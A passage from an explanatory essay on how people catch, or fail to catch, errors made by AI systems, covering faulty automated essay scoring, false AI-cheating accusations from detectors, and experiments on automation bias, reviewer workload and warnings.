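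The sample may not have been random across all the essays. The state called the fault temporary, so it may have affected only batches that nobody sampled. In that case f is zero among the essays people could have drawn, and the chance of missing the fault is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however many essays they read.

Or the readers may have scored the 140 essays correctly, but no one recognised the differences in scores as a sign of a fault. Two careful people often give the same essay slightly different scores. If the program and the readers normally agreed exactly on 70% of essays (an invented figure), the sample would contain about 22,500 disagreements, and the wrong essays would account for less than 1% of them. The overall rate of agreement would fall by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so anyone watching only that rate would see nothing unusual.

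Large gaps should have stood out more. In Lowell, one of the three wrongly scored essays was off by six points. If the share was the same in the sample, it would have included almost 50 such gaps. Three essays are far too few to estimate that share, but requiring someone to investigate every gap of four points or more would add little work. In its statement to Boston.com, the state did not say why the human check had missed the fault, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

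Crocker-Roberge suggested that scoring 10% by hand may not be enough. A larger sample wouldn't do much to reveal a pattern if readers already had 140 wrongly scored essays and nobody noticed one, but it would help individual pupils. With a 10% sample, any one wrongly scored essay has a 90% chance of not being read by a person, and there was a 73% chance that nobody would read any of the three from Lowell. Such a sample can show whether the program works well on average, but it leaves most pupils' scores unchecked.

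### Choosing which essays to reread

Other states choose some essays for human scoring deliberately rather than at random. The Texas Education Agency has people score a quarter of the written answers, made up of answers the program scored with low confidence and a random sample. New Jersey plans to send "unusual" or "borderline" answers to people, according to Government Technology.

This makes sense if the program is least reliable when it reports low confidence. But it gives little protection against a technical fault, because a malfunctioning program may wrongly give an essay a zero and still report high confidence.

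The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* describes another check. Since the high school exams of December 2025, people have automatically rescored the essays of students who fall one point short of the next level. In an invented example, the next level starts at 30 points. A student who deserves 30 but loses one point to an error gets 29, so a person rescores her essay. Another student deserves 34, but the program gives her essay 0 instead of 6, so she gets 28 and nobody rereads it. The rule is good at catching small errors that change a student's level, but it can miss much larger ones.

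Districts in Texas can also ask for a rescore. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 64,489 requests about reading exams in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in 2024. The state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

These changes affected less than 0.5% of all the written answers, but the state reread only a small share of them. The one in five probably overstates the error rate, since districts presumably sent in the scores that looked most suspicious. The true share of scores that were too low probably lies between the two figures. Scores that were too high are even harder to count, because a district has no reason to ask for a lower one.

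A computer had assigned 58% of the scores that the state raised, and people had assigned the other 42%, even though people score only about a quarter of the answers. This doesn't prove that people are worse at scoring, because they get the answers that are difficult for the program. But hiring more people would not remove all the errors. A spokesperson for the agency said that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

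### How a detector's flag became a withheld result

Rereading the Lowell essays was enough to score them again. It is much harder to tell from an essay who wrote it, and universities have used software to help.

Turnitin, a company known for software that finds copied passages, released a detector for AI-written text in April 2023. The detector gives lecturers a percentage and highlights the suspicious text. Lecturers can check a copied passage by comparing it with its source, but they have no source to compare with text flagged as AI-written.

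That month, Australian Catholic University (2023) told staff that they could use the percentage as an initial flag but should not refer a student for misconduct on that evidence alone. The university warned again in September 2024 that a positive finding did not automatically mean misconduct (Australian Catholic University, 2024).

Australian Catholic University's current *Student Academic Misconduct Procedure* sets out who should check a suspicion of misconduct. It may differ from the rules that applied in 2024.

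1. A lecturer reports the suspicion to the head of the unit, who has five working days to review the work and any software report, and may informally ask the student about it.
2. If there seems to be enough evidence, the head of the unit sends it to the academic integrity team the next working day.
3. An academic integrity officer has five working days to decide whether the evidence supports an allegation.
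4. The student receives the evidence and has ten working days to respond.
5. The officer has another ten working days to decide.

Without waits between steps, this takes about six weeks. If the investigation is still open when the study period ends, the team asks for "Results Withheld" to replace the student's result.

Up to three members of staff can therefore stop a false accusation before the student hears of it, but they add little protection if each only looks at the same highlighted report.

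Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes the case of Madeleine, one of the accused students. She was in her final year of nursing, on a placement and applying for jobs, when the university emailed to accuse her. It took six months to clear her. In the meantime her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate position. Employers could not have known from those words that the university had only an unproven suspicion about one assignment. But Bergin doesn't report hearing from any employer, so Madeleine's explanation is unconfirmed.

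A report highlighted 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. He submitted dozens of pages to show that he had written it himself. When he asked the university for more evidence, it sent him his essay again, without the highlighting.

Officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories. This reversed the usual burden of proof, because students had to show that they had not used a chatbot, which is hard to do. A student who types an essay directly and keeps no notes or drafts may have no evidence to offer. The university says it no longer asks for these records.

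An investigation can also hurt a student who is later cleared. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey of students who had been investigated. Only 22 took part, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

### How many students did the university wrongly accuse?

Internal documents that the ABC saw listed nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students had been wrongly accused. She said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

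These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. Those 600 could be half of the confirmed breaches only if there were at most about 1,200 breaches. Yet dismissing a quarter of the referrals would leave 4,500. Either the internal figures are too high, as Broadley says, or thousands of cases ended without a confirmed breach, for example with a finding of "poor academic practice", which is less serious than misconduct.

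The number of false accusations is unknown. A quarter of 6,000 would be 1,500 dismissals, but some of those students may have used AI without leaving enough evidence, and some students the university found guilty may have been innocent.

Broadley also said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but the ABC's documents indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Even if Broadley is right, some lecturers must have referred students on that basis, against the university's instructions. The students who spoke to the ABC waited months to be cleared.

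### What a 1% false-positive rate means

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays will still flag 100 of every 10,000 students who write their own essays. A reviewer who sees only the flags can't tell these students from the ones who cheated.

As with software that flags invented references, the share of flags that are false depends on how many real cases there are. The table combines the 10,000 honest essays with various numbers of AI-written ones, on the assumption that the detector catches 80% of the AI-written ones.

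| AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |

Although the detector is the same in every row, most of the students it flags are innocent when cheating is rare. When cheating is common, most flags are right, but 100 honest students are still under suspicion, and they may find it harder to get anyone to believe them.

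AI use now seems common. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI. The figure comes from Turnitin's own software, so it includes any mistakes the software makes. Where a course allows some AI use, the software can correctly flag work by a student who broke no rules.

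The risk to one student also adds up. If she writes 24 essays for her degree and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, she has a 21% chance of at least one. This assumes the flags are independent, which they probably aren't. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* warns staff that routine or formulaic writing may make a false positive more likely, so some students may get several false flags while most get none.

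### How accurate are the detectors?

Turnitin says its tool flags text only when it is 98% confident that AI wrote it. As the table shows, nobody can work out the chance that a flagged student cheated without knowing how many honest essays the software wrongly flags and how common cheating is, but the 98% figure is easy to misread as that chance. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says the university was still seeking details of the tool's sensitivity (the share of AI-written text it catches) and specificity (the share of human-written text it does not flag).

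Australian Catholic University tested Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 and found false positives "relatively rare" and false negatives "more common". These findings are hard to use without numbers, because "relatively rare" could mean 1% or 0.1%. According to the university's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, Turnitin found more false positives when the share of text flagged as AI-written was between 1% and 20%, and started marking those results with an asterisk.

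A university could measure the false-positive rate by running the detector on essays that students wrote before chatbots were available. It would need many essays, because a small sample can miss false flags just as it can miss a scoring fault. If the true rate is 1%, a test on 100 honest essays has a 37% chance of producing no false flags. The university would need about 300 honest essays without a single flag to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. Testing each subject separately would be better still, since nurses' reports and philosophy essays may get very different results.

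Such averages can also hide unfairness. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, has asked universities to consider whether detectors may be biased against disabled students and those whose first language isn't English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. One of its cases concerned a student with autism who had received a zero. The ombudsman's *Casework note* says complaints about AI remain few, but that count would leave out students who accept a false finding without complaining.

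### The case for using a detector as one piece of evidence

Even an imperfect flag can be useful if a lecturer combines it with a different kind of evidence, such as invented references, which anyone can check by looking them up. Suppose 30% of AI-written essays contain an invented reference, and so does one honest essay in 200, perhaps because the student copied it from a bad source. With 100 AI-written essays and 10,000 honest ones, the results would be as follows.

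| Evidence against the student | AI-written essays | Honest essays | Share that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Invented reference only | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Both | 24 | 0.5 | 98% |

Most essays identified by either kind of evidence alone would be by honest students, but nearly all of those identified by both would be AI-written. The flag also saves the lecturer work, by reducing the number of essays whose references need checking from 10,100 to 180. However, using both misses 76 of the 100 AI-written essays.

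The calculation works only if the second piece of evidence doesn't depend on the first. Australian Catholic University also told staff to look for writing that was repetitive, strayed slightly off topic or had the wrong focus. Many honest essays have these faults, and a lecturer who has just seen a score of 84% will notice them more easily. Similarly, the FBI examiner in the Mayfield case found extra features in the Madrid fingerprint after seeing Mayfield's. Lecturers could avoid this by writing down their doubts about an essay before opening the detector's report.

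Arcadia University, in the United States, kept Turnitin's detector and tells instructors to treat the percentage as a reason to look further, by considering the student's earlier work and talking to the student about how they wrote the essay. Arcadia also argues that with a built-in detector, staff upload less student work to websites the university hasn't vetted. This is a fair point, because a lecturer who loses the official tool may paste the essay into a worse one.

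Getting people to follow such advice is harder. The University of Melbourne also requires evidence beyond a flag before staff report a student, but students, tutors and student advocates told Farrago, the student newspaper, that people often fail to distinguish the two.

Australian Catholic University (2025) announced that it would pilot turning the detector off from 17 March 2025, and that lecturers would have to support any suspicion with other evidence. Accusations continued, and in September a student complained online of being accused of using AI to "create someone's heart rate" and asked how else one could write it. Lecturers can also wrongly suspect students, and their error rate is harder to measure than a detector's because nobody can ask every lecturer to judge thousands of old essays.

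The University of New England, also in Australia, switched off its AI detector in February 2026 after changing its assessments. Students there may use AI freely in some tasks and complete the others under controlled conditions, so staff no longer need software to estimate whether AI wrote an essay.

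## What decides whether a reviewer notices an AI error

The teacher in Lowell noticed wrong scores that the state's checks had missed. Experiments can help explain why one reviewer catches an error that another lets through.

A reviewer can make a mistake by approving incorrect output or by rejecting correct output. If she becomes more willing to object, she'll approve fewer errors but reject more correct output. To make both mistakes less often, she has to get better at telling correct output from incorrect output, which is harder.

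### Checking figures from emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote these sentences themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with similar tables.

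A computer randomly varied three conditions:

- Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The AI's figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then checked the same seven tables, the only ones the researchers counted. Four of the AI's figures in these tables were wrong. Participants judged about two-thirds of the tables correctly, and how often they caught an error depended heavily on its type.

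| Error in the AI's figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules about what counts | 31% |

Every screen listed the rules at the bottom, including one that a figure must cover the whole company, but many participants evidently couldn't apply them. One of the AI's correct figures was even harder to judge, because participants had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise it as correct. Only 21% accepted it, which is much worse than guessing.

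The kind of error made much more difference than any of the three conditions. There were only a few tables, so part of the gap may come from those particular tables. But the gap fits the Birmingham police report, in which the West Ham match was much easier to catch than the river claim.

### Extra work, first impressions and a bonus

Participants who had to type in the correct value marked fewer figures as incorrect than those who didn't, so they approved more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but these participants were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

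Both can be true. For example, if the extra work raised the share of wrong figures approved from 35% to 37% and lowered the share of correct figures rejected from 33% to 26%, accuracy on four wrong figures and three correct ones would rise from 66% to 68%, even though more errors would get through. In an error cascade, approving a wrong figure matters more than rejecting a correct one, because the wrong figure goes on to the next person, while somebody will usually recheck the rejected one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people mark errors and another correct them, so that marking an error doesn't create more work for the person who marks it.

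The first three tables had no clear effect on how participants judged the other seven. This is surprising because people often lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021), also cited by Beck and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. The results differ possibly because participants in the emissions experiment apparently got no feedback, so someone who approved the three wrong figures at the start had no reason to become more suspicious.

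The bonus made no difference either. It was worth only 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the fee, to a participant with an average chance of winning it, so the result is little evidence about strong incentives such as an opposing lawyer's wish to win a case. Paying reviewers more also can't help much with errors they don't understand.

### Why the sceptics did better

Before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a lower opinion of AI caught more of its errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who hadn't taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who thought well of AI.

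Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may be better at reading tables for other reasons. The design also favoured sceptics because four of the seven figures were wrong, and few employers would use a system that is wrong more than half the time. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%, and someone who approved every figure 43%.

The table below compares two invented reviewers, first under conditions like the experiment's and then with a system that makes 40 errors in 1,000 figures.

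| | Wrong figures approved | Right figures rejected | Accuracy, 4 of 7 wrong | Accuracy, 40 of 1,000 wrong | Errors let through, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 25% | 35% | 71% | 65% | 10 |
| Enthusiast | 40% | 25% | 66% | 74% | 16 |

The sceptic judges in the same way both times, but she is more accurate than the enthusiast in the experiment and less accurate with the better system. In the second case, she stops six more errors than the enthusiast but also rejects 96 more correct figures. That may be worth it for doses of medicine, but probably not for captions in a newsletter.

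### Reasons that persuade and reasons that are easy to check

Many AI systems give reasons for their recommendations. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether those reasons help reviewers find mistakes. They used a 2024 competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the first round of judging, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries on fairer access to healthcare. Sometimes they worked without AI, sometimes they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and sometimes they also saw its reasons.

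Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, showing screeners the reasons made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendation. But when the recommendation rested on a matter of judgement, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw reasons. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

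A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation. They made better decisions than people working alone, but adding the AI's reasons brought no further improvement. The trade journalist Heather Wright describes what appears to be a newer version in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). She reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, because reasons made screeners less likely to overrule the AI when it wrongly rejected an entry.

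The versions therefore differ on whether the reasons cancelled out the benefit of the AI, but each reports that reasons made people more compliant without improving their decisions. Decision quality was measured by closeness to the views of an expert panel, which could be wrong about an unusual idea. GPT-4 is also old by now, though newer models that write more convincing reasons wouldn't necessarily reduce this problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that, in another experiment, written explanations somewhat increased reliance on AI predictions but did not substantially change accuracy, however persuasive they were.

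A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its recommendation, so it can write fluent reasons for a wrong recommendation. Reasons are most useful when checking them takes less work than doing the task again. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than one, that multiply to 8,633. If a chatbot answers "89 and 97", anyone can check it with one multiplication, without trusting the chatbot.

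In the emissions tables, then, a note saying "2020 column, Scope 3 row" would make it easy to notice a figure from the wrong year, but it would do little for a reader who doesn't know whether that row covers the whole company. And if GPT-4 writes that a health project "lacks a realistic plan for growth", a screener can only check the claim by reading the entry and judging the plan, which was already her task.

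The time an explanation saves can decide whether a reviewer checks the AI's answer at all. If one answer in 20 is wrong and checking means redoing a ten-minute task, she spends 200 minutes on average for each error she finds. An explanation that cuts each check to one minute reduces that to 20 minutes.

Explanations can also help by giving people information they didn't have. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. So people may neglect some helpful explanations as well as being persuaded by unhelpful ones.

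### When errors become rare

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, as weapons are in X-rayed luggage. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If it also applies to reviewing AI output, reviewers become less likely to catch any given error as the system becomes more accurate.

Reviewers have some reason to follow up fewer of their suspicions when AI errors are rare, because more of those suspicions are then false alarms. In an invented example, six in ten wrong figures look odd to a reviewer, and so does one in ten right figures. If 200 of 1,000 figures are wrong, 60% of the odd-looking ones are wrong. If an upgrade to the AI leaves only ten wrong, that share falls to about 6%. After a few dozen false alarms, the reviewer may stop following up her suspicions and miss errors she could have caught.

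Keeping reviewers checking consistently also requires sharply higher pay as AI becomes more reliable, according to research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at £1, and her employer pays only for errors she finds. If one output in ten is wrong, the employer must pay at least £10 per error to make checking worth her while. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it must pay at least £1,000. An organisation may then reasonably decide to accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

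A lower detection rate doesn't mean that more errors get through in total, because

surviving errors = outputs × error rate × miss rate

The total falls as long as the error rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. The table extends the earlier example, in which the system is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer misses 30% of its errors.

| System and reviewer | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Miss rate | Surviving errors |
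|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Better system, same attention | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Better system, less attention | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Better system, break-even point | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| Better system, very little attention | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Much better system, no checking | 200 | 100% | 200 |

In the last row, the reviewer has stopped checking entirely, yet fewer errors survive than at the start. This happens whenever the new error rate is below the old error rate multiplied by the old miss rate, which here is 3%. A large enough improvement therefore reduces the number of surviving errors even if nobody checks, but a moderate one can increase it by leading people to stop checking too early. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, though. If the improvements mostly remove typing slips and leave errors like the ones only 31% of participants caught,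 the surviving errors may be worse even if there are fewer.

It's unclear how far reviewers' attention falls when AI errors are rare. A luggage screener looks for a visible object, whereas someone reviewing a summary has to compare it with a source, so the size of the effect may differ between the two tasks. The emissions experiment doesn't show this because errors were common for every participant. Either four or seven of the AI's ten figures were wrong, depending on the first three tables. An experiment on rare errors would also need far more material, because if one output in 100 is wrong, a participant has to check 1,000 outputs to see about ten errors.

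### More to review in the same time

A reviewer with more to read may miss more errors, even if her skill and the system's error rate stay the same. For example, a hypothetical reviewer receives 120 documents a month and has just enough time to check them properly. One in ten contains an error, and she misses 20% of the errors in the documents she checks, so 2.4 errors get through. Then her colleagues start writing with AI and send her 240 documents a month. She checks half of them properly and signs the rest unread. Now 2.4 errors get through in the documents she checks and 12 in the others, for a total of 14.4, six times as many as before.

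*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm where the workload doubled. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

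By April 2026, developers were each producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
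| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. On the same scale, the number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

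Approval without comment isn't always rubber-stamping, since a reviewer may read the code and find nothing wrong. He and colleagues also found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The researchers call these measures rough because they miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be hard to maintain. The study doesn't measure how many errors reviewers missed. Even so, a serious mistake in code can make a program fail, which alerts people even if nobody read the code, whereas a wrong figure in a board paper gives no such warning.

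*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers across 224 organisations wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, both on changes with detectable AI use and on other changes. The paper says this suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention.

Reviewers may look at AI-written code at least as closely as at a colleague's. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five AI agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. He and colleagues found something similar within their company, where AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. Both studies compare AI-written changes with human-written ones, not one year with the next, so their results are consistent with reviewers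 having less time for all code than before.

There is less direct evidence on time pressure. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showing that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. In the emissions experiment, where participants set their own pace, those who took longer missed fewer errors after statistical adjustment, but they also rejected more correct figures. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. More time seems to help people who know what to look for, but it may lead others to see problems that aren't there.

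### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Reviewers can also trust AI too little, so making them more sceptical won't necessarily help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found this fault in 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated how likely it was that patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

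The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight (under-reliance) and mistakenly treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

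A reviewer who gives an AI too little weight and always treats its evidence as separate from her own can be too cautious in some cases and too confident in others. In a simple example, a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds of disease, and the AI also reports odds of three to one. If the AI's estimate is based on separate evidence, the combined odds are nine to one, or 90%. If it is based on the same shadow, the odds stay at three to one, or 75%. A radiologist who always treats the AI's evidence as separate but gives it half its proper weight multiplies her odds by the square root of three. She ends up at about 84% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

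Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could not by itself make its help harmful, because even underused information improves a decision. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, as a court does when a bite-mark examiner already knows the DNA result. Given these mistakes, they calculate that most patients are best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would be best served by both. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information the human isn't already using.

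### How people can trust AI too much and too little

Scepticism helped in the emissions experiment, where most of the suggestions were wrong, but it would probably have hurt the radiologists, whose AI was better than most of them.

The same reviewer can also trust an AI both too much and too little. For example, a radiologist might disagree with the AI about ten patients, each of whom either has a disease or doesn't. The AI is right about eight of them, but she can't tell which eight, so she accepts its answer half the time at random. On average, she will reject four correct answers and accept one wrong one, and so diagnose five of the ten patients correctly. If she becomes more sceptical and accepts the AI's answer only a quarter of the time, that average falls to 3.5. If she always accepts it, she will diagnose eight correctly, but she will catch neither of the AI's two errors.

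An experimenter who looks only at the two wrong suggestions will conclude that the reviewer trusts the AI too much, while one who looks at all ten will conclude that she trusts it too little. This may explain much of the apparent conflict between Agarwal's results and the medical experiments with planted errors. Changing how much she trusts the AI overall can't solve her problem, because she needs a way to tell the two wrong suggestions from the eight good ones.

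This explanation is incomplete. The mammography experiment showed radiologists a single suggested rating, whereas Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, which may be easier to discount. The two groups also looked at different parts of the body, and the mammography group saw errors planted by researchers, while Agarwal's group saw an AI's real estimates. Researchers could test whether the form of the advice matters by showing radiologists the same errors as single ratings for some patients and as probabilities for others.

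## Which safeguards stop an error from travelling

Outside the laboratory, somebody has to find out which answers are wrong, whereas a researcher running an experiment already knows. The table compares eleven errors by who caught them. The first came from an automated fingerprint search and the fourth probably from generative AI.

| Case | Who caught it | Inside or outside the chain | What raised or confirmed the doubt | Did they have the original evidence? | What had already happened |
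|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid fingerprint | Spanish police | Outside | Their own comparison found no match | Yes | The FBI still arrested Mayfield and held him for two weeks |
| Birmingham police report | *The Sunday Times* | Outside | The Dutch police did not recognise some claims | Yes, through people who were there | The match took place without the away fans |
| Chinese ship | Military officials | Inside | Unknown | Unknown | Forces were preparing to board |
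| Georgia divorce | The wife, on appeal | Outside (opponent) | Two cited cases did not exist | Yes | The court had refused to reopen the divorce |
| New Jersey order | The defendants' lawyers | Outside (opponents) | False quotations | Yes | The order had stood for three weeks |
| Mississippi order | The defendants | Outside (opponents) | Wrong parties and missing statements | Yes | The order had paused a state law |
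| Mississippi hospital lawsuit | The medical center's lawyers | Outside (opponents) | Quotations missing from the transcripts | Yes | No ruling yet |
| London diabetes diagnosis | A nurse and the patient | Inside, with the patient's help | The patient said he wasn't diabetic | Yes | A screening invitation had gone out |
| Deloitte's review | An academic | Outside | Books that the named author had not written | Yes | The final report was public |
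| South Africa's AI policy | A civil rights group and News24 | Outside | Articles that did not exist | Yes | The Cabinet had approved the draft |
| Massachusetts essays | A teacher | Inside, at the end | Scores that looked wrong | Yes | Districts had preliminary scores |

In eight of the eleven cases, whoever caught the error was outside the chain, and in at least ten, they went back to the original evidence or to someone who had it. The way cases become known could explain much of this seemingly strong pattern.

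A company's reports might contain 100 errors, of which colleagues catch and quietly correct 80, outsiders find five, and nobody finds the other 15. A list of known cases would then include only the five that outsiders found, even though colleagues caught sixteen times as many. The 15 undetected errors are probably also of a different kind, because outsiders can look up a book or a court case but not the evidence behind a secret report.

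The people who caught errors mostly had both the evidence and a reason to test the claim against it, such as a case to win or a patient to treat. Having the evidence wasn't enough on its own, because many people who missed the same errors had it too. Pauliah's lawyer had the transcripts, the West Midlands commissioner had the Dutch inspectorate's report, and the FBI's verifier had the fingerprint. Outsiders also missed errors. The court's own expert in the Mayfield case agreed with the FBI, and the opposing lawyers in *Noland* overlooked 21 false quotations.

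Catching an error doesn't stop it unless somebody also acts on the doubt. The FBI arrested Mayfield despite the Spanish police's objection, and the reviewer in London saved the false diagnosis after spotting it.

### Warnings

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence telling people that the software makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such a warning in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants used the mix of dark and light cells in images of tissue samples to decide whether a patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI suggested answers for the first 60 samples. It was wrong on the ten with one particular mix of cells. The table shows how often participants got those ten wrong.

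| Experiment | What participants were told | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% |
| 1 | The AI is right 80% of the time | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI suggestions | 4% |

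Vicente and Matute's first experiment suggests that telling people an AI's error rate makes them more careful than telling them the equivalent success rate. In the second, a general warning nearly halved the mistakes. But when the researchers repeated that test in the third, the difference almost disappeared, and both groups with AI did far worse than people working alone.

Most participants in the third experiment knew that the AI made mistakes, yet they still followed many of them. Afterwards, 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the unwarned ones said they had noticed errors. These participants estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

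Participants then classified 25 more samples without AI. On the samples that the AI had been getting wrong, the warned group misclassified 15%, the unwarned group 24% and the group that never had AI 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people stop repeating the AI's errors, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had worked alone. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly either, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

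A stronger warning can backfire. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked people either to sort abstract shapes into two types or to tell real photographs from AI-generated images, with advice from a simulated AI that got worse partway through. Participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions, contrary to what the researchers expected. Participants' trust in the AI also rose after its advice got worse, whichever instruction they had received.

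The difficulty of the tasks may explain some of the difference. People could classify the tissue samples almost perfectly without help, so those who ignored the AI could rely on their own judgement. In pilot tests of the shapes, some people did no better than chance. Telling such people to be sceptical gives them a reason to reject advice but doesn't help them find the right answer.

A general warning also applies equally to right and wrong answers. The traffic light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was more specific. But the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, so the trial can't show which of the two raised their scores.

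### Short courses and practice

Training is meant to teach people what a warning does not. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19. The researchers randomly gave each pupil either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The pupils then tried eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers beside them, half of which were wrong.

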